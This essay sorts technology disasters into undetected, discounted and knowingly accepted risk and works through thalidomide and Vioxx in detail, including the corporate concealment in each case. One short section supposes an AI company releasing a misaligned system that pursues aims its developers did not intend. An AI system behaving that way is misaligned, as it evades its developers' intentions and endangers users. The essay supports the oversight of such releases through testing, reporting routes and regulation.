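# Technology disasters sorted by whether the risk was undetected, discounted or knowingly accepted, and what the pattern implies for AI

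## Three ways a known or unknown danger gets through

A technological disaster is a large accident caused by a machine, a product or an industrial process rather than a natural event such as a flood or an earthquake. Examples include explosions at fertiliser works, airliner crashes and medicines that injure the people who take them. Downer (2010) writes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that until the late 1970s, engineers were almost the only people who studied the causes of such accidents. Social scientists then started to study the organisations around the machines, especially what people in those organisations had known beforehand.

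A dangerous technology reaches the public because somebody approves the launch, puts the drug on sale or keeps the plant running. In any given disaster, those people may not have known of the danger, may not have believed in it, or may not have minded it enough to stop. These cases call for different remedies. Another safety test might have helped people who did not know of the danger, but it would have done very little for people who knew and went ahead.

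### Undetected, discounted and accepted risk

Here, a hazard is one specific way a technology can cause serious harm, such as a seal failing in the cold. The deciders are the people with the power to launch, sell, continue or stop.

A risk is undetected when nobody responsible for the technology has evidence that the hazard could cause the harm. In 1921 about 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser exploded at a BASF site in Oppau, Germany, and killed more than 500 people. Carl Bosch, the company's leading engineer, blamed natural factors that nobody could yet explain. Wood, Allford and colleagues accept this explanation in *Technological risk* because the chemical industry was so young, although Bosch had an obvious interest in offering it.

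Downer has a better-documented example. On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers already knew that the skin of some early 737s cracked, but they believed the cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. They also believed that if the skin did rupture, metal straps would confine the tear to a panel or two and let the air out harmlessly. Downer calls the result an "epistemic accident", one that follows from engineering beliefs that are logical and well founded but wrong. Whether the risk counts as undetected depends on which hazard is meant, because engineers knew about the cracking but did not expect a whole section of cabin to tear away suddenly. US investigators also faulted the airline's maintenance, so someone who considers the missed cracks rather than the straps may judge the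 accident less forgivingly.

A risk is discounted when evidence of it exists inside the organisation, but the decision-makers judge the danger small or never receive the evidence in a form that persuades them. A common type is transmission failure, in which people lower down or outside the organisation know of the hazard but the decision-makers do not. Outsiders count only if they had some way to reach the organisation, like a supplier whose warning letter nobody opened. If the only people who know have no dealings with the organisation, the risk is undetected.

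Accepted risk means that the people who made the decision believed the danger was serious and went ahead anyway. This is a grave charge, and a signed form alone cannot prove it. Engineers and managers in hazardous industries routinely sign waivers and tick boxes marked "acceptable risk", which shows that they completed a procedure but not what they believed. A manager who signs because she thinks the danger is remote has discounted the risk, whatever the wording on the form. Showing that she knowingly accepted it requires evidence of what she believed, such as an email, sworn testimony, or an estimate of expected deaths that she read and did not dispute.

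### The sorting rule

Each case is sorted by identifying the hazard, the decision-maker and the date, then asking which single change would have stopped the decision. The risk was undetected if stopping the decision would have required new evidence. It was discounted if the organisation already had the evidence and believing it would have been enough. It was accepted if the decision-maker had the evidence and believed it, so that only different incentives or someone else with the power to refuse would have made a difference.

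In this invented example, a firm makes electric bicycles. The hazard is a battery that catches fire when the owner charges it while it is wet. The decider is the head of product, who approves the bicycle for sale on 1 March.

Suppose nobody at the firm has ever charged a wet battery. The testers work indoors, and the supplier has sent no warning. The firm would have stopped the sale if it had spent an afternoon testing wet batteries, so the risk is undetected.

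Or suppose a technician soaked six batteries in November and one began to smoke. The head of product read his report, decided he must have damaged that battery when he opened the case, and approved the sale. This risk was discounted, because the firm had evidence of the danger and she did not believe it. The risk would also count as discounted if the technician's supervisor had filed the report under charger faults and she had never seen it. That would be a transmission failure, and sending her the report would have stopped the sale.

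Now suppose she read the report, believed it, and expected a few customers to lose their homes. A redesign would have taken until August, so the firm would have missed the season and the bank would have called in its loan. She accepted the risk and approved the sale. More tests on soaked batteries would not have changed her decision, because she already believed what they would show. A large enough fine or a safety officer with a veto might have stopped her.

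She could have signed the same form in every version, with "residual fire risk: acceptable" printed above her name. Her signature records an informed acceptance only in the version where she believed the report.

One disaster can fall into several categories, because the classification depends on when each decision was made as much as on who made it. If the first house burns down in June and the firm learns of it, the risk may still count as undetected for the sales in March, but not for the sales in July.

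The rule is harder to apply when incentives shape belief. People with sales targets have a reason to disbelieve bad test results, so different incentives might have changed the head of product's belief as well as her decision. A case still counts as "discounted" if the record shows real disbelief, however convenient that disbelief was. This gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, which some readers will find too lenient.

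### Turner's 84 inquiries

This way of thinking draws mostly on the work of Barry Turner, a British sociologist. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Turner examined the public inquiries into three major disasters. He based his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) on a larger study of 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government published over eleven years.

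Turner's main finding was that disasters develop over time, in a sequence that *Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) sets out stage by stage. At the start, people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions that fit those beliefs. During the "incubation period" that follows, events that do not fit the beliefs accumulate, and people either fail to notice them or misread them. Then an event, possibly a small one, exposes the gap in the defences, and the harm follows at once. Rescuers improvise, and afterwards an inquiry sits and people revise their beliefs and rules. The three disasters in the 1976 article had each been incubating for years.

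Later researchers focused on the incubation period. Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" is one account of what happens inside an organization during that period, as repeated departures from a safety standard come to seem normal because no disaster follows.

Turner found four patterns in how people miss warnings while a disaster develops. First, they start from wrong assumptions. They hold rigid beliefs about where danger lies, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or focus on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a bigger one. Second, the situation is so complex that information gets lost, either because it is buried among irrelevant facts or because no one person has all of it. Third, people break safety rules without anyone noticing, because the rules are out of date, ambiguous, or unknown to those who break them. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down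 a danger even as things start to go wrong.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later reduced Turner's answer to five ways information fails, which Ansell quotes in *Disaster Incubation*. Information that is "completely unknown" leaves a risk undetected. Information that people note but don't fully appreciate leads to a discounted risk. Fragments that nobody puts together and bad news that nobody passes up to senior managers are usually transmission failures. The remaining item is information that doesn't fit existing categories. If somebody in the organisation has it, this is also a form of discounting, in which the reader of a report can't recognise what it describes.

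The list includes nobody who knows of the danger and goes ahead, but this doesn't show that knowing acceptance is rare, because Turner's definitions would have excluded it. In a passage that Bills and colleagues reproduce, he limits the incubating chain to events that people did not perceive or misperceived. He thought an incident caused only by a bad response to a recognised warning was more likely an "accident" than a disaster. His 84 reports therefore support the claim that warnings commonly go unheeded over long periods, but they are little help in estimating how often people took a warning seriously and went ahead anyway.

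Turner wrote that powerful groups get to specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they think necessary, and that this affects what everybody else knows and expects. But he treats power as something that shapes perception, and his account largely leaves out the executive who sees the danger clearly and prefers the money. Turner also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, which may have inclined him to interpret their decisions more charitably.

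### Choo's three impairments

Thirty years after Turner's book, Chun Wei Choo, who studies how organisations use information, divided missed warnings differently, into three "information impairments" (*Organizational disasters*, 2008). With an epistemic blind spot, people do not heed a warning because it does not fit their beliefs or they have no frame for recognising it. With risk denial, they register the warning, often in a formal report, but discount it because of their values, norms and priorities. With a structural impediment, they recognise the warning, but the organisation's rules, roles and divisions leave the information incomplete and the response ineffective.

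The cases that Choo classes as blind spots are not undetected risks, despite the name. One is the attack of 11 September 2001. On 10 July of that year, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to several colleagues that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to the United States for flight training. In August, the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. The president's daily intelligence brief of 6 August was titled "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US", but senior officials expected an attack overseas. Under the sorting rule this is discounted risk, with some transmission failure, since a person who knew of both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest could have seen more significance in them.

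Choo's other example of a blind spot is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but the case is hard to classify. US Senate investigators counted more than a dozen red flags that should have prompted the board to ask hard questions. Choo writes that the board "knowingly" let the company move at least $27 billion, almost half of its assets, off its balance sheet. In his account, the directors had come to share a belief that such practices were a necessary part of doing business at Enron, and nothing indicates that they thought the transactions would sink the company. Their votes were formal acceptance, but calling it informed acceptance would require evidence of what they expected to happen.

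Risk denial is the closest match to discounted risk. Choo's examples are the painkiller Vioxx and the collapse of Barings Bank. In mid-1994 Barings' internal auditors reported that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was in charge of both the front office, which makes the trades, and the back office, which settles and records them, and they recommended separating the two jobs. The chief executive of the investment bank, the finance director, the head of treasury and risk, and the chief operating officer all saw the report. By February 1995 nobody had acted on it, and Leeson's unauthorised trades had lost about $1 billion. The warning had reached the right people, so this was not a transmission failure.

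Choo, however, says managers deny a risk because they think it "small or acceptable", feel they can ride it out, or do not want to expose their own mistakes. This category includes both managers who discount a risk because they think it is small and managers who think it is large but accept it. The second group needs quite different handling. If any of Choo's cases involve knowing acceptance, they would be in this category.

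Structural impediment overlaps with transmission failure but is distinct from it. Choo applies it to the space shuttle *Columbia* and to a case at the Children's Hospital in Boston. In May 2003 a five-year-old boy there had a seizure after epilepsy surgery. An epilepsy specialist, on the telephone, ordered doses of medication below the standard protocol, partly to protect data that the team needed for the next phase of treatment. The doses alarmed the neurology resident at the bedside, who did not intervene. They also surprised an intensive care doctor, who telephoned the specialist but felt that the decision was the specialist's to make. By the time a senior physician arrived, the boy had stopped breathing.

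The specialist knew that the doses were low and hoped they would be enough, which is ordinary discounting. The doctors who had doubts did not think the decision was theirs to make. The sorting rule starts by naming the decider because of cases like this, which also show that the decider can be hard to identify.

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) sorts surprising extreme events into those that nobody knew of, those that other people knew of, and those that people judged too improbable to believe in. These correspond roughly to undetected risk, transmission failure and discounted risk. Accepted risk has no place in the scheme, because a person who expects the harm is not surprised by it. Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman come closer to including it in a *Harvard Business Review* article, which West summarises in *Best In Brief*. They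 want leaders to recognise a threat, give it priority and then mobilise against it. A leader could do only the first two, so the scheme allows for someone who knows and does not act, though a failure to mobilise may come from weakness as easily as from choice.

Choo recommends gathering information widely and trying other ways of framing a problem to counter blind spots, open discussion and outside criticism to counter denial, and more sharing of information between departments to counter structural impediments. These remedies should help people who would stop if they understood the danger, but he offers none for people who understand it and continue anyway.

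### The same routes for AI

An AI company could release a dangerous, misaligned system, one that pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, by any of the three routes. If no test brought out the bad behaviour, the remedy is better tests and better methods for examining the system's inner workings. If a test did bring it out, but managers put the result down to a quirk of the test or never heard about it, more testing would mostly produce more results for them to explain away. It would be more useful to agree in advance which result halts a release and to give testers a direct way to reach whoever decides. If managers believed the result but released the system anyway because a competitor was about to release its own, better tests and reporting would not stop them. Stopping them would take a regulator with the power to block the release, liability large enough to outweigh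 the gain, or an agreement that also bound the competitor.

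## Thalidomide: a harm nobody tested for beside a harm that was played down

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that damaged nerves in the hands and feet of adults who took it for months, and deformed children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. Its West German maker, Chemie Grünenthal, was receiving complaints that pointed to the nerve damage more than two years before it stopped selling the drug. The link with birth defects came out much later, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug within two weeks of hearing about it from the doctor who had traced it. The same managers dealt with both hazards, but they knew such different things about each that their handling of the two should be judged separately.

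### From launch to withdrawal

Grünenthal launched thalidomide in West Germany on 1 October 1957 under the brand name Contergan, according to *Contergan* (2017), a collection of historians' essays edited by Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm. Anyone could buy thirty tablets at a pharmacy for 3.90 marks without a prescription. West Germany had no medicines act until 1961, and companies could put a drug on the market with no effective check. Grünenthal advertised Contergan as non-toxic, which appealed to buyers because the usual sleeping pills, barbiturates, could kill in overdose. By spring 1960 it was the country's most popular sleeping pill and its second-best-selling medicine after aspirin. By the company's figures, about a million people were taking it every day in autumn 1961. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that firms sold thalidomide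 in 46 countries. On 26 November 1961 a Sunday newspaper reported a doctor's suspicion that the tablets deformed babies, and Grünenthal took them off the German market the next day.

Nobody knows how many children the drug harmed. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm report that serious estimates go up to 10,000 worldwide, about half of them in West Germany, while *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives 10,000 as a minimum. The German compensation foundation had registered only 2,646 people by March 2016, including 284 who had died. In 1988 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had counted 3,049 survivors. Doctors had no duty to report cases, and some of the damage is internal and hard to attribute to the drug. Miscarriages and stillbirths are mostly missing from all these figures.

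### What Grünenthal knew about birth defects

*The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002) establishes that nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before people started taking it. Grünenthal's defence is that it met the standards of the day and that no one in the 1950s tested what drugs did to foetuses (New Statesman, 2013). The second claim is false. Botting cites tests of meprobamate, another sedative, that a researcher named Berger published in 1954, two years before Grünenthal's scientists published their own animal results. Berger fed the drug to rats for fifteen months, mated them in the twelfth week and checked whether the newborns were normal. One study can't establish what was customary, however, and the Society of Toxicology says such tests became systematic because of thalidomide.

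It's less clear that a test like Berger's would have caught the problem. Thalidomide rarely deforms the limbs of common laboratory rodents, according to the University of Pittsburgh. Rat foetuses more often die in the womb, which a tester would see as smaller litters and might easily attribute to something else. After the withdrawal, George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the British licensee, gave the drug to pregnant rabbits, and their young had shortened front legs. He published the results within five months. So a rabbit study in 1956 would probably have exposed the hazard, which a rat study might have missed.

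The first known victim, a girl born without ears, was born at Christmas 1956, before thalidomide was launched. Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, writes that her father worked for Grünenthal and had given the drug to his pregnant wife. Nobody could have learned much from a single case like this, and the pattern took years to appear. In September 1960 two doctors described two severely malformed children born on consecutive days in the same small town. By early 1961 German paediatricians could see an epidemic, but they were considering infections, radiation and failed abortions as possible causes, as well as drugs.

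One of them, H. Weicker, came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. He had collected twenty cases, and five of the mothers mentioned Contergan. He dropped the idea because he believed that Americans also used the drug widely, and American babies were not being born this way. The drug was not on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, said in an oral history for the FDA that the agency held copies of a letter from Grünenthal which gave this false impression. She doubted that the company could have been confused about it.

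The obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar deformities in Sydney between 4 May and 8 June 1961, found that all three mothers had taken thalidomide, and persuaded his hospital to stop using it on 13 June. He told Distillers' Australian representatives, who promised to pass his concern to London. According to Botting, it reached London on 21 November.

By then Lenz had reached the same conclusion in Germany. On 11 and 12 November he visited two families who both mentioned Contergan, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide* adds that one mother of a malformed baby had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug, and that this led him to suspect it. He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and sent a registered letter the next day.

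The criminal trial did not settle whether anyone at the company had suspected earlier that thalidomide caused malformations. Seven executives went on trial on 27 May 1968 on charges that included negligent homicide, and picture alliance records that the case ended without a verdict on 18 December 1970, after a settlement. The judges accepted that thalidomide caused both the nerve damage and the malformations, but they considered each defendant's guilt too slight to continue. Historians have since worked through the prosecution's files, though Grünenthal refused to open its own records to Beate Kirk, who wrote the first detailed German study in 1999. Michael Magazanik, a lawyer who worked for Australian victims, says in The Conversation's *Nazis, lies and spying private detectives* that doctors identified the surge in malformations only in early 1961. The available evidence is consistent with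 the company not knowing about the malformations before November 1961, but part of the evidence is still in the company's own archive.

### The nerve damage

No such doubt exists about the nerve damage. From April 1959 doctors and pharmacists were telling Grünenthal's representatives about patients with giddiness, prickling skin and abnormally cold hands and feet. In October a neurologist, R. Voss, wrote that three patients who had taken Contergan for a year had polyneuritis, an inflammation of many nerves. The company falsely replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

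On 14 April 1960 Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's head of research, wrote in an internal memo quoted by Ruthenberg that reports of side effects were increasing and that doctors and pharmacists wanted the drug sold only on prescription. He wanted the company to do everything it could to prevent this, because so much of its turnover came from over-the-counter sales. Contergan brought in almost half of Grünenthal's revenue that year. *Before thalidomide* puts Mückter's own share of the profits from product sales at one percent or more, worth over 1.9 million marks between 1951 and 1961.

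Voss presented his cases at a congress in Düsseldorf two weeks after the memo, and other doctors began to report more cases. When another neurologist, Horst Frenkel, wrote a paper on twenty patients, Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961, for reasons Botting could not establish. Doctors unintentionally helped the company because, as one of the essays in *Contergan* explains, those who noticed a side effect usually wrote only to the manufacturer. Grünenthal could therefore see the whole pattern, while each doctor saw a few patients.

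By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases. Grünenthal dropped its opposition to making the drug prescription-only but continued to sell it.

### Why Kelsey said no

The American firm Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. Kelsey had started work there on 1 August, and her supervisors gave her the application because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. If the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, even through an oversight, approval was automatic. A reviewer could prevent this by declaring the application incomplete and asking for more information. Kelsey did so on 10 November, after taking advice from Barbara Moulton, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*.

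Kelsey's first objections were about the quality of Merrell's application, not nerve damage or birth defects. The chemist reviewing it found unresolved problems and mistranslated German. The pharmacologist wondered whether the drug looked harmless in animals because they barely absorbed it, a possibility Somers had also raised. Kelsey thought the roughly thirty doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, called one section meaningless jargon, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. At this stage she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe, only that Merrell had not shown it was safe, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

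In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. A Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, described four patients with painful nerve symptoms after eighteen months or more on thalidomide. Kelsey asked Merrell about it. Its representative, Joseph Murray, had already seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. He went to Europe and came back suggesting that the problem was not very serious and might come from poor diet. She was not impressed, and in May she wrote to him that the firm had not been forthright in disclosing the evidence.

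She then reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, it might also injure a foetus, which could be exposed for as long as nine months. Grünenthal had not made this connection, or at least had not acted on it. Doctors were beginning to worry about the effects of drugs on foetuses and newborns. Hormones given against miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls, and an antibiotic had poisoned newborns whose livers could not break it down. Kelsey had also once studied the effect of quinine on embryos. She asked Merrell what it knew about thalidomide in pregnancy, and it could offer only a study of women in the last months. She had not expected missing arms or legs, and was very surprised when Murray telephoned on 30 November with the news from Germany.

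Kelsey could block the drug without having guessed the right harm, because she only had to show that the evidence of safety was missing. Even so, Merrell might have got approval in 1961 if it had answered her other questions better. It would not do a pregnancy study, but it was willing to print warnings about pregnancy and nerve damage on the label. Großbölting and Lenhard-Schramm caution that comparisons between American and German regulation often leave out the role of chance.

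### The American "trials"

Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the law let a company hand out an unapproved drug for clinical trials. Merrell supplied more than a thousand doctors, though the list of investigators it gave Kelsey had only thirty or forty names. Those doctors gave the tablets to an estimated 20,000 patients. Merrell's salesmen told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

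Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, published under his own name a paper on thalidomide in late pregnancy that Merrell's medical director had written. Ruthenberg reports more than a dozen documented malformations and stillbirths among babies Nulsen delivered. A real trial with proper records might have found the hazard before Lenz and McBride did.

After the German withdrawal, Merrell sent its first warning on 5 December 1961, but only to a limited group of investigators. The rest did not hear until February or March 1962. The FDA assumed the company had matters under control and did not ask for the full list of doctors until April. The FDA eventually found about seventeen affected children in the United States, though Kelsey did not think the count was complete. In roughly half of these cases, the mothers had obtained the tablets abroad.

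### The 1962 amendments

Congress had been arguing over new drug laws for five or six years. It unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments almost immediately after the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962.

Before the amendments, Kelsey could refuse a drug for lack of evidence, but only if she objected before the sixty days ran out. The Independent says the FDA had to show that a drug was unsafe, which only partly matches her experience. After the amendments, a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time. It needed the FDA's approval and, as Global Health NOW explains, had to prove that the drug worked. The amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 also made companies submit chemical and animal data before testing a drug on people, name their investigators and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors had to get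 patients' consent.

Requiring proof that drugs work would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it did put people to sleep. The rules on trials dealt with what had gone wrong in America. Grünenthal never tested whether the drug harmed reproduction, and the FDA had no guidelines on such studies until 1966, according to the University of Pittsburgh. Even then the system could fail in other ways, as it later did with the painkiller Vioxx.

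### The verdicts

From 1959, Grünenthal's managers discounted the risk of nerve damage. Mückter may have knowingly accepted it from April 1960, since in his memo he treated the reports as a threat to sales and didn't dispute them. But he didn't write that he thought the injuries were serious, and people can hide complaints they believe are exaggerated. By the standard of proof used here, the risk still counts as discounted, but only narrowly.

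The risk of birth defects was undetected at Grünenthal until Lenz telephoned on 15 November 1961. The company then discounted it for the twelve days it kept selling thalidomide. Distillers discounted the risk from the day McBride told its Australian staff, because his warning did not reach London at first. At Merrell the risk was undetected until 30 November. Merrell then discounted it by leaving most of its doctors unwarned for months, apparently hoping the suspicion would prove wrong.

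Many people will find "undetected" far too lenient a label for Grünenthal's case. The company chose not to look for harm in pregnancy, and *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* describes how it deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take the drug safely. It also had two years of complaints about nerve problems. Kelsey had far less information, but within a few months such complaints led her to ask whether the drug could harm a fetus. In the company's defense, few firms tested drugs in pregnancy, and a rat study might have shown nothing. As late as April 1962, Josef Warkany, probably the leading expert on birth defects, doubted that thalidomide was the cause.

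The label describes what the managers knew and doesn't excuse them. Failure to look is a borderline form of undetected risk, because the company could have gathered some of the missing evidence. Managers who tried to hold back Frenkel's paper had little reason to order a study that might produce worse news, so someone else needed the power to require one.

If Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug because of the nerve damage, it would also have spared many of the children. Requiring a prescription would not have been enough. Sweden required one from the start, and more than a hundred children there were still born with deformed limbs.

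## Vioxx: a warning in the trial data explained away

Vioxx was an arthritis painkiller that the American company Merck sold from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 80 million people had taken it. Choo lists Vioxx as a case of risk denial. Grünenthal had denied risk by telling doctors that it had received no complaints, but Merck published most of its bad result and explained it away. In March 2000 a large trial showed more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among patients on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen prevented heart attacks. This was a reasonable guess, but Merck had billions of dollars at stake and turned down a study designed to test it.

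### Why a painkiller might cause clots

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach lining, so people who take these drugs for years sometimes develop bleeding ulcers. Merck designed Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) to block COX-2 but not COX-1.

Both enzymes also affect clotting. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which causes them to clump. COX-2 helps to make prostacyclin, which reduces clumping and widens blood vessels. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol explained in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2001) that Vioxx might make clots more likely because it lowered prostacyclin but not thromboxane.

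Merck's scientists discussed clots before the launch. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes a February 1997 email in which Briggs Morrison warned that without COX-1 inhibition "you will get more thrombotic events and kill the drug". His colleague Alise Reicin suggested keeping patients with heart disease out of the trial so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Berman treats the exchange as evidence that Merck already knew of the danger. Morrison's remark is easier to defend than Reicin's reply, because he may only have meant that patients would go without the protection aspirin gives.

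### The VIGOR trial

In 1999 Merck enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in a trial called VIGOR. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx (rofecoxib) a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, and half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, reported that after a median of nine months, ulcers, bleeding and similar stomach problems were about half as common on Vioxx. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients. Cardiovascular deaths were equally common in the two groups.

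The paper presented the heart result as a benefit of naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2, rather than as a four- or fivefold risk on Vioxx. It also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), gives the full count as 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). At least two of the trial paper's authors had known about the missing cases more than four months before publication. One of the investigators told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* that those outside Merck had not known, and that these events were not part of the predefined study. Merck stood by the results.

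Merck's explanation had some scientific support. In laboratory tests naproxen suppressed platelet clumping by 93 percent, about as much as low-dose aspirin, and aspirin does prevent heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues also wrote that the trial's planners had foreseen fewer clots on drugs like naproxen, so Merck probably did not invent the idea after seeing the results. But Shari Targum, who reviewed the data for the FDA, noted that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the explanation. When Reicin looked for evidence that any painkiller of this type protected the heart, she found only one study, of a different drug, flurbiprofen.

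### Why VIGOR could not settle the question

Every patient in VIGOR took either Vioxx or naproxen, so nobody knew how many heart attacks similar patients would have had on neither drug. The trial gave only the ratio between the two groups' heart-attack rates, which was 5. That ratio is the effect of Vioxx (its heart-attack rate divided by the rate on no drug) multiplied by the protection from naproxen (the rate on no drug divided by the rate on naproxen), so many combinations of the two could have produced it.

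| If naproxen prevents this share of heart attacks | Vioxx multiplies the risk by |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 30 percent, about as many as aspirin | 3.5 |
| 70 percent, as in the flurbiprofen study | 1.5 |
| 80 percent | 1.0 |

If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the trial recorded only 24 heart attacks, so the true ratio of the risk on Vioxx to the risk on naproxen could have been much lower than the observed 5. If the ratio was at the bottom of the confidence interval and naproxen worked as well as aspirin, Vioxx raised the risk by only about a fifth. Merck had grounds to say that naproxen's protective effect might explain much of the difference, but not that it explained all of it.

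A trial of Vioxx against a placebo would have taken naproxen out of the comparison. Arthritis patients can't go a year without pain relief, so the trial would have had to enroll people with some other condition. Merck could also have compared Vioxx with a painkiller that has little effect on platelets, such as diclofenac. If about 0.5 percent of people on placebo have a heart attack each year, a trial needs roughly 4,500 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which would make it only a little larger than VIGOR.

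Merck discussed running a study of heart safety in 2000 and decided against it. According to Berman, the company saw no "compelling marketing need" and worried about the message such a study would send.

### The evidence from 2001 to 2004

An FDA advisory panel examined the full VIGOR data in February 2001. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the panel, thought naproxen's protection explained the result "at least in part". The panel recommended that the label mention the heart risk, and nobody proposed withdrawing the drug.

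Six months later Mukherjee, Nissen and a third colleague published a more worrying analysis. They counted strokes, unstable angina and sudden deaths as well as heart attacks, and found that the risk was 2.38 times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, they also compared Vioxx with the placebo groups from four aspirin trials. Each year 0.74 percent of people on Vioxx had a heart attack, against 0.52 percent of those on placebo. The comparison is weak because rheumatoid arthritis, which the Vioxx patients had, itself raises the risk of heart attacks, as they acknowledged. They called a trial designed to measure the heart risk "mandatory".

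Merck already had some placebo data. In April 2001 its staff pooled two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory, and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx against 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain this difference, although the counts included deaths from all causes and so did not prove that Vioxx harmed the heart. In July the company sent the FDA a count that left out patients who died after stopping the tablets, which reduced the gap to 29 deaths against 17.

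The FDA and Merck argued over the label until 11 April 2002, 22 months after the agency received the VIGOR results. The new label mentioned the heart attacks but, as Berman describes it, placed them below the stomach benefits.

APPROVe, the trial that settled the argument, had been enrolling volunteers since February 2000. It tested whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps by giving 2,586 people either 25 mg of the drug or a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on the day the trial ended.

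Merck said the danger appeared only after 18 months of use. In the first 18 months, the trial counted 22 cardiovascular events in the Vioxx group and 20 in the placebo group. Afterwards it counted 24 and 6. But the researchers chose the 18-month dividing line after seeing the data, and the early counts are too small to rule out a doubled risk. HealthDay reported that a later follow-up counted 59 events in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group, and found that the relative risk stayed much the same over time.

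### When the risk became visible

In November 2004 researchers in Berne and Bristol pooled 18 trials of Vioxx in the order their data had become available. By the end of 2000 the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that on the comparison treatments (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. However, much of this data came from VIGOR, and the trials with placebo groups alone showed no clear increase. The team therefore also pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it prevented about 14 percent of heart attacks, far too small an effect to explain the VIGOR result. Several of these studies came out in 2002, so Merck did not have them all in 2000.

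In a 2009 study summarised by HealthDay, Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials. The 30 trials included 20,152 people. In the data up to December 2000, the rate of deaths and clotting events on Vioxx was about twice the rate on placebo, but chance could explain the difference. By June 2001 the estimated increase was 35 percent and borderline significant, and by April 2002 it was 39 percent and clearly significant. A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods". Ross and his colleagues had all worked as consultants for people suing the company.

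An analyst who included the naproxen comparisons could have seen the risk by the end of 2000, and one who insisted on placebo data could have seen it between mid-2001 and April 2002. Only Merck had all the data throughout.

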